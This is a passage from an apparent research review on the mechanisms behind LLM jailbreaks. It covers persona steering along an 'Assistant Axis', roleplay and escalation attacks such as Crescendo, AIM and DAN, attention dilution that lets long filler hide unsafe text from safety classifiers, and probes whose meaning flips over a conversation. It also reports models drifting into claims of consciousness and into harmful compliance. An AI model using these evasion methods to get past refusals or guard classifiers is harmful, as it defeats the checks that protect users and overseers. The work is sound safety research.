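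Yoo and colleagues repeated the steering with a different persona prompt, called AIM, and 315 harmful requests in each of nine languages. Steering Qwen 3 32B towards the assistant reduced clearly harmful answers from 51.1% to 22.9%, and steering away raised them to 57.7%. When steering away, an axis from the language of the conversation had a larger effect than the English axis, but only by about two percentage points. So the English axis remains useful even in languages where the assistant direction is quite different from the English one.

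### Drift in ordinary conversations

A model can also move along the axis when nobody is attacking it. Lu and colleagues had three frontier models play users in four kinds of conversation: coding, writing, therapy-like talk and philosophical discussion of AI. Each simulated user held 100 conversations of up to 15 turns with each target model for each kind. The researchers averaged the target model's activations over each response and projected the average onto the axis.

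Activations stayed near the assistant throughout the coding and writing conversations. They moved well away from it in the therapeutic and philosophical ones, for every target model and simulated user. In one conversation, Qwen at first hedged about its own awareness but ended by telling a user with worried relatives that they were "touching the edges of something real".

To find the cause, the researchers converted about 15,000 user messages for each model into numerical summaries of their meaning and used these to predict where the next response would fall on the axis. The summaries explained 53% to 77% of the variation in position ($R^2$), but only 10% of the variation in how far the response had moved since the previous turn. Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits kept the model near the assistant. Messages in which users disclosed distress or pressed the model to describe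 its own experience moved it away.

The second figure can be low even when the first is high, because the change in position depends as much on the previous message as on the latest one. Suppose a technical question always brings the model to 5 on the axis. The change is then +4 after a philosophical message that had left it at 1, and 0 after another technical question. The first figure may also be high partly because of the mix of conversations, since telling coding from therapy would be enough to predict much of the difference in position.

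These results suggest that the user's messages move the model away from the assistant, rather than any momentum of the model's own. The conversation's history could also matter, because a simulated user writes each message in reply to the model's earlier answers. Placing the same final message after different conversations would separate the effect of the message from the effect of the history. Models can also drift from an assigned character. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2024) found that Llama 2 70B drifted from the persona in its system prompt within eight rounds of talking to itself, and attributed this to declining attention to that prompt.

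In one of Lu and colleagues' case studies, the model's activations moved back toward the assistant. They told Qwen to be an information broker who deals in insider trading, and its activations moved far from the assistant as it answered unethical requests. The user then asked for ordinary explanations, such as how a hobby trader should do research. After enough of these, the activations returned to the assistant's usual range, even though the persona prompt was still in the context. Qwen then refused the next harmful question, about a fake passport, in half of the runs.

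The same pattern makes escalation jailbreaks hard to explain on this view. A Crescendo conversation about Finnish soldiers consists of historical and practical questions, the kind that kept models close to the assistant. If the activations stay there while the model explains how to make a weapon, it can't have complied because it moved away from the assistant. The four kinds of conversation didn't include such attacks, so whether the activations stay there is untested.

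### Distance from the assistant and harm

On this view, a model should also be more willing to do harm the further it is from the assistant. Lu and colleagues tested this on Qwen 3 32B and the other two models in two-turn conversations. In the first turn, the model took on one of the 275 roles and answered one of ten unrelated questions, which gave 2,750 starting points. In the second, it received one of 440 harmful questions. The first answer's position on the axis correlated with the rate of harmful answers in the second turn ($r$ = 0.39 to 0.52).

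Squaring those values shows that position accounts for about 15% to 27% of the variation in harm between starting points. Answers near the assistant very rarely led to harmful ones, while answers far from it did so in some roles but not others. The angel and the demon were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. The researchers therefore describe distance as making harm possible, while whether it occurs depends on the character. Even this may overstate the effect of distance, because the role prompt determines both the position and the behaviour, and the correlation can't show that one causes the other.

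A persona can even make a model more cautious. In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026), a "Safety Monitor" persona raised the refusal rate on JailbreakBench attacks from 53.2% to 70.9%, so some personas evidently refuse more often than the default assistant does.

This suggests measuring the kind of character as well as its distance from the assistant, and persona vectors are one way to do so. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B on answers written by an evil, a sycophantic or a fabricating character. Prompts that matched the trained character then made jailbreaks much more successful, and the researchers found that the fine-tuned behaviour and the jailbreaks relied on overlapping representations of character. But these characters had been trained into the models,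 and an ordinary chat model might not have an equally well-formed evil character for a prompt to activate.

### Persona directions and the refusal direction

*Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* found that the refusal direction is almost at right angles to the assistant axis at layer 20 of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The cosines were −0.12 in Llama and −0.06 in Qwen, whereas one might expect positive values if refusal belongs to the assistant. The study took the refusal direction from the last token of prompts and the axis from responses, which could hide some similarity. Directions at right angles in one layer can also interact in later ones, so the angle doesn't rule out a causal link.

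The study looked for such a link with a "compliant persona" direction. This direction is the difference between the model's mean activations under eight instructions to share everything it knew and under eight instructions to withhold, deflect or refuse. Its cosine similarity with the refusal direction was −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen, and its cosine similarity with the Assistant Axis was about 0.1 in both. Adding it at layer 20 cut Llama's refusal rate on 313 harmful requests from 97.4% to 1.6%, and Qwen's from 69.0% to 31.9%. However, only 42.2% of Llama's steered answers were harmful. Another 56.2% were neither harmful nor refusals, and were typically incoherent or off topic.

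The researchers argue that the model still computes refusal and that the persona blocks its expression in the late layers. In Llama, they added the persona direction at layer 20 and removed it at layer 22, and the refusal rate returned to 85.9%. Removing a random direction at layer 22 instead left the rate at 1.6%. Removing the persona direction at layer 20 restored refusals almost completely, but this isn't evidence about later processing because it simply cancels the addition. Removing it at layer 18 did not restore refusals, which is also uninformative because the direction had not yet been added.

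Adding the refusal direction back at layer 14 had almost no effect on Llama's refusals, while adding it at layers 22 and 24 together raised the refusal rate to 65.5%. This difference is consistent with a block that acts in later layers. But after the layer 14 intervention, one automatic judge classed 98.1% of the answers as unsafe while another found practically no harmful detail in them, so the intervention may simply have damaged the output.

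A larger doubt is that the direction may represent an order to comply rather than a character. Half of the instructions used to derive it tell the model to be unhelpful, and the other half tell it not to hold back. If the direction does represent such an order, its effect on refusal is weak evidence about what happens when a model plays a pirate or an information broker.

*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) instead took a persona direction from the text that roleplay jailbreaks wrap around a request. This direction pointed the same way as refusal in the transformers it tested, but the opposite way in models without attention. Perhaps transformers have learned to treat roleplay prompts as suspicious, so the prompt strengthens the refusal signal and the model complies despite it. A stronger refusal signal is hard to reconcile with *HARC*, in which the DAN persona lowered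 Llama's refusal score.

In the same study, roleplay attacks still succeeded 38.0% of the time after strengthening refusal alone, 79.5% after removing the persona direction alone, and 17.5% after doing both. Persona and refusal therefore seem to contribute separately to whether the attacks succeed, at least under these interventions.

Changing the model's impression of the user can have a similar effect. *Who's asking?* (2024), which worked mostly with Llama 2 13B, found that steering this impression changed refusals more effectively than steering refusal directly. The model remained the assistant but interpreted harmful requests as more innocent, which is closer to the third view than to the fifth.

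### Which part of a roleplay prompt matters?

Persona jailbreaks usually include more than a character. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, divided four roleplay prompts into a persona, a scenario and closing instructions about the task. They tested every combination on four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Adding the scenario to the instructions raised harmful compliance by 38.4 percentage points, and adding the instructions to the scenario raised it by 53.7. Adding the persona to both raised it by only 12.4.

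Many of the requests were already succeeding by that stage, so the persona could add less. Its effect on the activations also mattered little. When the researchers shifted the activations just before the answer back towards their average without the persona, harmful compliance fell by 16.1 points in Gemma 2 9B and 3.7 in Llama 3.1 8B, and hardly changed in the two Qwen models. When they did the same for the scenario, with no persona in the prompt, compliance fell by between 13.2 and 71.7 points. However, steering against the scenario also made Llama and Gemma refuse many more harmless requests.

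The four prompts were set in academic threat analysis, military intelligence, a security exercise and the study of historical cases. These settings call for analysts and researchers, roles that lie at the assistant's end of Lu and colleagues' first component. The prompts may therefore succeed without taking the model far from the assistant. Chowdhury and colleagues didn't measure the Assistant Axis, but doing so would be a good test, since the fifth view doesn't readily explain a jailbroken model that is still close to its default character.

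When roleplay overturned a refusal, the late layers kept 75% to 80% of the contrast between harmful and harmless requests at the tokens of the request, along the contrast's original direction. At the tokens that open the assistant's reply, they kept only 9% to 14%, compared with 26% to 30% when the model still refused. This extends the fourth view's pattern to roleplay. The comparison in Llama and Qwen has a flaw that matters for studying the assistant character, because only the plain requests came with the system message "You are a helpful assistant". Gemma had no system message in either condition and showed the same pattern.

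A model playing a role may not have stopped being the assistant, either. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compares Gemma 3 4B as the default assistant, as one of four characters (a janitor, a teacher, a factory robot and a dog), and as the author of a story. It uses sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features that often match recognisable concepts. In the middle layer studied, the assistant shared 44 of the selected features with the roles but only 7 with the stories. Features that make the model talk like the assistant were still partly active in the roles, but had vanished from the stories by that layer.

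On this evidence, the assistant is still present when it plays a role, and only a character in a story replaces it. Roles and stories shared a set of features for immersion, as opposed to detached commentary. These features sometimes became active in ordinary conversations with emotional users, at once in Gemma and gradually over several turns in Llama 3.1 8B. Danilov and colleagues regard them as a counterpart to drift along the Assistant Axis. Amplifying certain early-layer features could bring the assistant back, making Gemma break off a role it had already begun and comment on how it would play the part. The roles and requests were all harmless, so it is unknown whether refusals would return with the assistant.

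## Sixth view: attention to the harmful request is spread too thin

The sixth view is mainly about the length of the added text, while the first five depend on its content. To refuse a request, a model has to attend to certain words in it. Attention weights add up to 1, so each token added to the prompt takes some weight from those words. On this view, a long enough prompt leaves them too little weight to trigger a refusal.

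An attention head gives each token a score, raises $e$ to the power of that score, and divides the result by the total for all tokens. Suppose a harmful request has 20 tokens that each score 2, and the prompt also has $F$ filler tokens that each score 0. The request's share of the attention is

$$\frac{20e^2}{20e^2 + F} \approx \frac{148}{148 + F}$$

The request's share of attention is about 37% with 250 filler tokens and about 0.5%, or 80 times smaller, with 32,000. To keep the share at 37% with 32,000 filler tokens, each token of the request would need a score of about 6.9. Each doubling of the filler raises the required score by only 0.7, so training could in principle produce a head that raises its scores enough to maintain the share.

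### Classifiers that miss a harmful passage

The most detailed measurements come from safety classifiers, which are language models trained to label a prompt or a reply as safe or unsafe. *LongGuard* placed one labelled passage among extracts from Wikipedia and varied the total length from about 250 to 32,000 words. Across 13 classifiers, the share of unsafe passages detected fell from 76.0% to 25.1%. Accuracy on safe passages hardly changed on average, so the classifiers were increasingly answering "safe" rather than just guessing more often.

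To separate dilution from length, the researchers also filled the whole text with copies of the unsafe passage. Detection then fell only from 85.4% to 67.5%. So most of the original drop comes from the filler, although length alone has some effect. The comparison is imperfect because a hundred copies are also stronger evidence than one.

For six of the classifiers, the researchers then measured the attention from the prompt's last token to the unsafe passage, averaged over all heads and layers. This attention fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1 between the shortest and longest texts, while attention to the filler rose. When copies of the passage replaced the filler, attention to unsafe text rose slightly.

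The next measurement was each classifier's score for "unsafe" minus its score for "safe". The average difference shrank in all six classifiers as the filler grew, and for many passages the difference fell below zero, which changed the verdict to "safe". The difference did not generally fall when copies were used instead of filler. With filler, the classifiers' average detection rate dropped from 79% to 29%. PolyGuard still caught 50.3% of unsafe passages in the longest texts, but Llama Guard 3 caught only 14.5%.

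Across 48 combinations of six classifiers and eight lengths, attention to the passage correlated with the output score at 0.76, and the output score correlated with detection at 0.88. After the researchers controlled for length, the correlations were 0.65 and 0.83. They say this is consistent with attention affecting the output score, which then affects detection, but doesn't prove causation. Differences between the classifiers that persist across lengths could produce part of the correlations. One classifier, NemotronGuard V2, departs from the pattern. It caught 17.1% of unsafe passages at 4,000 words but 25.1% at 32,000.

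### Why attention falls less than the simple case predicts

A 3- to 5-fold fall is much smaller than an 80-fold one. The unsafe passages were often longer than 20 tokens, but this explains only part of the gap. If the passage's tokens scored only 2, attention to it would fall about 18-fold even if it filled the shortest text.

Some heads must therefore give the passage much higher scores. If the 20 tokens in the simple case scored 6, their share would fall from 97% to 20%, or about fivefold. *LongGuard* found selective heads. In the shortest texts, 5% of heads accounted for 28% to 52% of all attention to the passage. The most consistently selective heads were mainly in the later middle layers, and they favoured the passage over the filler at every length.

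The simple case also gives the passage the same share of attention wherever it appears, but the classifiers missed more passages in the middle of a text than at its ends. For prompts, this gap grew from 6.7 percentage points in the shortest texts to 30.9 at 16,000 words. Subject matter, which the simple case leaves out, made a difference too. Detection rates were 1.7 to 4.5 points higher when the filler was on a similar topic. The researchers suggest that related text keeps the risk active in the model's processing, which would be an effect of content rather than length.

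### Restoring the lost attention

Two experiments on texts of 8,000 to 32,000 words tested whether the lost attention causes the misses. In the first, the researchers hid the filler so that the classifiers could attend only to the passage and the template, and detection rose from 47.8% to 70.2%. When they hid the passage instead and kept an equal amount of filler, the classifiers still answered "unsafe" 24.0% of the time. These were false alarms, since no unsafe text was visible, so some of the 47.8% may have been false alarms too.

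In the second experiment, the researchers multiplied the last token's attention to the passage by 2, 4 or 8 in the most selective 5% of heads, then rescaled the weights so they added up to 1. Detection rose by 1.5, 3.8 and 6.4 percentage points. The same change in randomly chosen heads lowered detection very slightly.

The selective heads therefore have a causal role, but it was small in this test. Even the largest multiplier, which exceeded the average fall in attention, recovered much less than hiding the filler did. Most of the loss probably arises in other heads or at earlier tokens, which the second experiment didn't change. *LongGuard* also builds a defence on these heads.

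### From classifiers to chat models

A classifier that misses a passage can still give a verdict, but a jailbroken chat model has to process the harmful request to answer it. Dilution therefore can't have hidden the request completely. The view needs a narrower claim, that the heads that trigger refusal stop detecting the request before the heads that interpret it do. Experiments on classifiers can't test this claim, because classifiers don't answer requests.

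Many-shot prompts consist mostly of harmful dialogues, so they are closer to the texts made of copies than to a passage surrounded by Wikipedia text. The six classifiers still detected only 39.4% of the longest many-shot prompts, compared with 93.3% of the shortest. Harmless filler can't explain that drop. Part of it comes from YuFeng-XGuard, which imitated the examples and gave no readable verdict on 88.1% of the prompts.

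*LongGuard* does compare some of its classifiers with a chat model. Three of the six are fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. In the longest texts, the chat model's heads that attended most to the harmful passage gave it about 1.7% of their attention, compared with 3.2% to 9.4% in the classifiers. The ranking of heads was similar before and after fine-tuning. Chat models therefore seem to have heads that can find a harmful passage, but these heads attend to it less than the classifiers' heads do. *LongGuard* doesn't examine whether this affects refusal.

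Chat models asked to look for harm also recognise it less well in longer texts. Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, asked Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B to pick out toxic, offensive or hateful sentences from a numbered list. The models found a smaller share of the harmful sentences when the list contained more harmless ones. However, they labelled far too many sentences as harmful when judging them one at a time, and the number they chose from a list was closer to the true number. They may therefore have missed some sentences because they applied a stricter standard to lists, rather than because their attention was weaker. The study didn't measure attention.

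### Attention during jailbreaks

In *Attention Slipping*, Hu, Chen and Ho (2025) tested four chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They measured attention from the last token of the jailbreak prompt to the harmful request, then divided it by the attention the request receives without the jailbreak, so 1 means no change.

One attack appends a 60-token suffix and repeatedly changes its wording. In Gemma 2 9B, the median ratio was about 0.8 with the initial suffix and 0.3 with the final one. Because the suffix stayed the same length, the extra tokens can explain only the drop from 1 to 0.8, and the larger drop to 0.3 came from the wording. Arditi and colleagues saw a similar shift of attention from an instruction to a suffix in their small Qwen model.

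Hu and colleagues report the same pattern for many-shot prompts. They replaced randomly chosen parts of the examples with the letter "x", which kept the length roughly constant. When they left more of the original text in place, the request received less attention and the attack succeeded more often. This supports a link between attention and jailbreaking but counts against the idea that all text dilutes attention equally.

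To test the link between attention to the request and refusal, the researchers divided the attention scores by a number below 1, which widens the gaps between tokens. In the simple example, dividing by 0.5 turns the request's score of 2 into 4 and raises its share of attention among 32,000 filler tokens from 0.5% to 3.3%. The success rate fell to an average of 51% on jailbreak prompts that had all worked before. But the change could also concentrate attention on the jailbreak text. The researchers note that the model might then miss the harmful intent and give a harmless answer, so the lower success rate doesn't show that attention to the request restores refusal.

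Attention to a request can also depend on the model's instructions. *DETAM* (2025) found that the five attention heads most sensitive to jailbreaks attended much less to harmful requests when the prompt put helpfulness first than when it put safety first. Low attention may therefore be partly a result of the model's shift towards compliance rather than its cause. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) reports that long harmless reasoning weakens refusal and that attention to the harmful request declines as the reasoning gets longer.

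### Refusal in long contexts

Dilution alone doesn't seem to be enough to prevent refusal, because models usually respond safely to a plain harmful request even in a very long text. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) tested this as a control, placing each of 100 harmful requests in up to 64,000 tokens of other text and following it with a neutral question about the material. At the longest length, 15 models gave safe responses in 95% of cases on average, compared with 100% without the extra text. Fourteen of them stayed above 90%, while Gemini 3 Flash fell to 55%. "Safe" here means only that the model didn't fully carry out the request, so the figures could include partial answers. Even so, the rates would probably have been far lower if refusal depended on the request's share of attention, which would be about 0.2% in the simple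 case.

Longer contexts don't always lower refusal rates either. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents harmful tasks followed by up to 200,000 random tokens. GPT-4.1 nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%. Grok 4 Fast's rate fell from about 80% to about 10% according to the paper's abstract, but by about half according to its results section. GPT-5 kept refusing at a high rate. Dilution could explain Grok's fall but not GPT-4.1 nano's rise. The researchers suspect that something other than safety training triggered GPT-4.1 nano's refusals. At the longest length, Grok could also no longer complete harmless tasks, so the extra text impaired much more than its refusals.

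Tool calls also add context. Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026), in *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, tested 11 models that accept images, with and without tools such as zooming and text recognition. With tools, every model failed to refuse more often, by an average of 5.7 percentage points. Among requests that a model had refused without tools, failures became more common as it made more tool calls. The researchers attribute this partly to dilution. However, the model decides how many calls to make, and it may refuse before making any if it recognises that the request is harmful.

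In a more controlled test, the researchers repeated the request and image just before the final answer. This lowered the failure rate by 7.6%, as expected if attention is diluted, although a repeated request is also more recent and may act as a reminder. The dilution explanation fits less well with another test, in which they replaced the zoom tool with a fake one that returned the original image unchanged. If the harmful content needed reinforcement, showing the image again might have helped, but the failure rate was almost the same with the real tool (34.0%) and the fake one (34.2%).

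These refusal rates don't distinguish a model that misses the harm from one that notices it and answers anyway. *LongSafety* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) includes a benchmark that scores the two separately, using multiple-choice questions about long texts. Fine-tuning on long examples improved both scores. It also improved long-context safety more than fine-tuning on the same questions without the long texts, even when the researchers added general long-context training. Weaker recognition of harm in long texts therefore comes partly from a gap in training and is not an unavoidable result of attention weights adding up to 1.

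### What attention weights leave out

An attention head multiplies each token's attention weight by a vector computed from that token, then adds up the results. A weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 50 contributes as much as a weight of 0.5 on a vector of length 10. A fall in attention therefore doesn't by itself show how much less information the head passes on.

Earlier layers may also have gathered information about a request's harm into a single token by the time the model reaches the end of the prompt. Zhao and colleagues found such a signal at the request's last token. A later token could get this information by attending to that token, with little attention to the request's other words. Kramár and colleagues likewise found that, in very long prompts, a probe that learned which tokens to weight detected harm that an averaging probe missed.

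Dilution also doesn't easily explain cases where compliant examples work better than neutral text of the same length. The examples may draw more attention away from the final request because they resemble it. If 2,000 added tokens score 0, the request in the simple case keeps 6.9% of the attention. If they score 2, as the request does, it keeps only 1%. But examples in which the assistant refuses similar requests would draw away just as much attention, and they should make a refusal more likely. To explain the difference, the view would have to include what the model takes from the examples, as the first two views do.

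## Does a direction found in short prompts keep its meaning in a long conversation?

Many of the studies above fit a direction or probe to short prompts and then use it to score long ones. If the score falls, either the model no longer represents the harm, or it represents the harm along a different direction. The third view depends on the first explanation being correct, because Bullwinkel and colleagues trained their probes on single exchanges and applied them to conversations.

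Suppose a model's activations average (4, 1) for harmful requests in short prompts and (0, 1) for harmless ones. The direction between them is (4, 0), so only the first entry affects the score. After a long conversation, the averages might be (1, 5) for harmful requests and (1, 1) for harmless ones. Both averages get the same score along the old direction, but a direction fitted to the long conversations, (0, 4), separates them as well as the old one did in short prompts.

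### A factuality direction that flips

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, studied this problem using factuality instead of harm, mainly in Gemma 3 27B. They wrote yes/no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and balanced them so that "Yes" was right as often as "No". They gave the model each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and recorded the activation at the answer. They trained a linear probe on 90% of the general questions to distinguish true answers from false ones.

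The first version of the probe failed when the researchers told the model that it was opposite day and showed it just two questions with wrong answers. On new questions, the probe scored false answers as more factual than true ones. A direction for ethics flipped in the same way. The probe may have tracked the answer that suits the conversation, which is normally also the true one. To rule this out, the researchers added opposite-day versions of the questions to the training data, so that the probe had to separate true from false answers in both settings.

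They summarised the results with a margin score. Let $\phi(q, a)$ be the probe's score for answer $a$ to question $q$, and let $a_i^+$ and $a_i^-$ be the true and false answers to question $i$. Then

$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \left[\phi(q_i, a_i^+) - \phi(q_i, a_i^-)\right]$$

If the true answers to two questions score 3 and 2 and the false ones score −1 and 0, the margin is 4 + 2 = 6. If the true answers later score −1 and 0 and the false ones score 2 and 1, the margin is −3 − 1 = −4. A negative margin means the false answers score as more factual overall.

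The researchers replayed two conversations to Gemma as though it had taken part in them. In one, a model discusses whether it is conscious. In the other, a model praises the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. The margin for general science questions stayed roughly the same throughout both. For questions on the conversation's topic, such as whether the model has subjective experiences, the margin became negative. This happened in every layer where the probe could reliably detect factuality. Those layers began about a third of the way through the model.

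Some of the stability on general questions may come from how the researchers chose the layer, because one criterion was that the probe classify general questions correctly in these same conversations. However, the contrast between general and on-topic questions also appeared in the other layers.

The model's answers changed along with the margin. Its accuracy on chakra questions fell from 77.8% without the conversation to 0% after it, and its accuracy on consciousness questions fell from 86.4% to 36.4%. Accuracy on general facts fell only from 99% to 95% in both conversations.

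The direction may have meant "true according to the current character" all along, rather than changing its meaning during the conversation. Short prompts couldn't reveal the difference. Training the probe on opposite day stops it from simply tracking whichever answer the model would give, but not from tracking what the character sincerely believes. Someone playing opposite day doesn't believe the false answers, while a spiritual guru does believe in chakras. Either way, the probe misclassifies claims about the conversation's topic. A harmfulness direction could have the same problem if it tracks what the assistant would consider harmful.

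### Roles, arguments and stories

Lampinen and colleagues favour a role-play explanation, in which the representations change to suit the part the model is playing. When two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the factuality scores swung back and forth depending on which side was speaking. This supports the role-play explanation because a lasting change in what the model represents as true wouldn't reverse with each message.

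A live conversation gave much the same result as a replayed one. The researchers repeated the user's side of the consciousness conversation, with small changes where needed, and let Gemma write its own replies. The margin for consciousness questions flipped here too.

They also ended the chakra conversation with an extra turn in which the user says the model has been under evaluation and the model criticises its earlier answers. The margin for chakra questions moved back towards the correct answers but didn't fully recover. Unexpectedly, the margin for general questions shrank, although the model still answered 94.8% of them correctly. A probe's score can therefore weaken while the behaviour it is supposed to track hardly changes.

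Stories had much less effect. The margins hardly moved after the model had apparently written a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun. They moved somewhat more after a story about a conscious language model that shared Gemma's name, but still far less than after the conversations. Content about a conscious model is therefore not enough to cause the flip. Danilov and colleagues found that the assistant disappears when a model writes a story, but they measured activations during the story, while Lampinen and colleagues asked their questions afterwards, so the two findings don't conflict.

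These results are most relevant to persona jailbreaks, which also give the model a part to play. The Crescendo conversation about Finnish soldiers assigns no part and contains no false claims to adopt, so it may not cause a similar flip. The evidence is also narrow, because the researchers tested only a few conversations. They could repeat only the opposite-day test on Qwen 3 14B, which scored 52.2% on the consciousness questions even without a conversation, about the same as guessing.

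### Steering with opposite effects

The factuality probe uses activations at the answer token, after the model has given its answer, so it can't show what caused that answer. For a steering test, Lampinen and colleagues fitted a second direction at the token before the answer, which predicted whether the model would answer "Yes" or "No".

Steering along this direction made the model more likely to say "Yes" to questions about chakras when there was no prior conversation, but more likely to say "No" after the chakra conversation. On the consciousness questions, steering had a similar effect with and without the conversation. A direction that works as intended in one long conversation may therefore have the reverse effect in another.

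The reversal is a problem for the equation that Bigelow and colleagues proposed for the first view, because the equation assumes that steering adds the same amount to the log odds whatever the prompt. Their exploratory finding that a persona direction changed after a single example is also evidence against this assumption. But Lampinen and colleagues steered along a different direction from the one whose margin flipped, so their test doesn't show that the flip itself affects the model's answers.

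### Does this apply to harm?

Lampinen and colleagues didn't test a harmfulness direction. Other studies suggest that what a prompt asks the model to do matters more than its length. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) compared truth directions found with and without an instruction to judge whether a statement is correct. For simple factual tasks, the two directions were almost at right angles, but directions from differently worded instructions were closely aligned.

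A probe can still work well on prompts much longer than those it was trained on. Kramár and colleagues trained one probe to detect cyberattack requests without using any very long prompts. It missed only 3% of the attacks hidden in very long prompts full of code, and flagged 1.2% of harmless prompts of similar length. The probe may have kept working because the code gave the model no new role to play. The same probe missed 26% of multi-turn attacks, even though its training data included some.

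When a probe trained on short prompts fails on conversations, retraining it on conversations can appear to solve the problem. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) used probes on four models of 8 to 12 billion parameters to detect whether a user had supplied enough information for an answer. In the middle and late layers of three models, probes trained on single questions had an AUROC of 0.20 to 0.55 on conversations. A value below 0.5 means the probe ranks pairs of cases wrongly more often than correctly. Probes trained on conversations reached about 0.93.

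But a classifier that used only the words in the user's messages reached 0.91, and one that used only how far the conversation had progressed reached 0.934. A refitted probe might therefore succeed by detecting the wording or the stage of the conversation rather than the property under study. An old probe can also miss information that the model still represents.

This also affects how to interpret the rising harm signal that Husieva and Alvarez found, because they derived their conversation direction from final turns. If the representation of harm changes during a conversation, that direction will work best near the end, even if harm was equally detectable earlier along another direction.

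### Pitfalls and how to detect them

Length is the easiest property to mistake for harm, because attacks often have more turns than the conversations used for comparison. *PsychoPass* (2026) trained classifiers on the paths of 7,525 conversations through a space of text embeddings, which are numerical summaries of meaning. The number of turns was the most important input, and when the researchers removed it, the length of the path became the most important. They recommend reporting results with and without matching conversations for length, since the difference shows how much length contributes. In Kamiński and colleagues' study, comparing conversations only at the same turn lowered the refitted probes' AUROC from about 0.93 to between 0.76 and 0.86.

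The choice of token can change a result just as much. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tested a truth probe on personas that contradict the facts. The probe scored 0.628, close to chance, at the last token of the statement, while a probe of the same design scored 0.900 at the end-of-turn token. Researchers can detect this problem by repeating the measurement at neighbouring tokens and by ending every request with the same word and punctuation mark.

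Differences in topic can skew a score in either direction. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) compared 750 escalating conversations with 132 harmless ones, all three turns long. Its drift score measured how far each conversation had moved from its first turn. The harmless conversations scored higher because they covered a wider range of topics. A threshold low enough to catch 90% of the attacks would also have flagged 97.7% of the harmless conversations. Comparing attacks with harmless conversations on the same topic would expose this error.

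When topics are hard to match, researchers can remove the topic direction from the activations and check whether the result still holds. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) did this with models trained to adopt personas from past eras. The models seemed to have shifted towards representing the beliefs of their persona's era as true, and this shift remained after the researchers removed the direction for the era's topics.

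Explicit wording is harder to separate from harm, because harmful requests often contain words such as "bomb" or "steal". *False Sense of Security* (2025) found that probes for malicious requests relied heavily on such words and on the phrasing of instructions. In one comparison, the probes' accuracy fell from at least 99% on four harmful datasets to between 18% and 37% on versions that controlled for these patterns. A simple check is to train a classifier on the text alone. If the classifier does as well as the probe, the probe's accuracy is no evidence that the model represents anything beyond the wording.

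Averaging over tokens can hide a strong signal. If one token scores 10 and the rest score 0, the average is 1 across ten tokens but only 0.01 across a thousand. Taking the highest score avoids this dilution, but a longer text has more tokens that might score high by accident. On very long prompts, one such probe from Kramár and colleagues caught every attack but also flagged 82% of the harmless prompts. Reporting missed attacks and false alarms separately at each length reveals both errors. Averaging over conversations can blend sudden changes at different turns into a smooth curve.

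A two-dimensional plot may leave out the property of interest, especially if its axes capture little of the variation. In one of Bullwinkel and colleagues' plots, they capture only 6.7%. Every such plot should therefore state this percentage. *NeuroBreak* (2025) instead plots the harmfulness direction on the horizontal axis and the largest remaining source of variation on the vertical axis. This kind of plot should show only examples that weren't used to find the direction, because a direction chosen to separate the training examples will almost always appear to separate them.

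Husieva and Alvarez used an attack's success or failure as a proxy for refusal, but not every failed attack ends in a refusal. Chowdhury and colleagues avoided this problem by sorting answers into harmful compliance, refusal and everything else, and by recording separately whether each answer contained a refusal. Applying these labels to a sample of failed attacks would show how many were refusals.

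Five handmade conversations may contain thousands of tokens, but these don't count as thousands of independent cases because tokens from one conversation share a topic, a style and an author. Researchers can leave out each conversation in turn to see whether the result changes. They should also keep all the tokens from one conversation together in either the training data or the test data.

Finally, only an intervention such as steering can provide evidence of cause. A high AUROC cannot, since even a classifier that never used the model's activations scored 0.91 in Kamiński and colleagues' study.

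### A sound measurement

None of the studies described so far combines all the necessary controls. A better experiment would have five steps.

1. Fix the final request. The same harmful request should follow every context, word for word, and so should a harmless request on the same topic. In an escalation jailbreak, these requests replace the attacker's last message. The experiment then measures how the conversation changes the model's processing of a known request, which isn't quite the same as measuring the original attack.

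2. Match each attack with a harmless conversation of the same length and topic. For the Finnish example, this could be a discussion of the Winter War that never turns to making weapons. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) shows one way to control for length, which is to replace the model's earlier replies with neutral text repeated to the same length. That study matched the number of words, but a study of activations should match the number of tokens.

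3. Refit the direction at each depth, meaning after one turn, two turns and so on, and report its scores alongside those of the short-prompt direction. The test conversations should have different goals from the training ones. Two directions fitted to different samples will differ somewhat by chance, so each depth also needs a comparison between directions from two halves of its own data. In Kamiński and colleagues' single-question datasets, such halves differed by 14 to 29 degrees.

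4. Measure at several positions, including the last token of the request, the template tokens after it and the first tokens of the answer. A single position can mislead, as *HARC* found when PAIR hid the harm in the request but not in the answer. The measurements should also cover several layers.

5. Intervene at each depth. The researchers would steer once with the short-prompt direction, once with the refitted one and once with a random direction of the same length. If only the refitted direction restores refusals late in a conversation, the short-prompt direction no longer has the effect it had at the start. The harmless requests would show whether the steering simply makes the model refuse everything.

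The first two steps make it possible to separate the effect of escalation from the effect of having any conversation at all. Suppose the average scores along the short-prompt direction at one token are as follows:

| Context | Harmful request | Harmless request | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 1 | 6 |
| Harmless conversation | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Escalating conversation | 3 | 1 | 2 |

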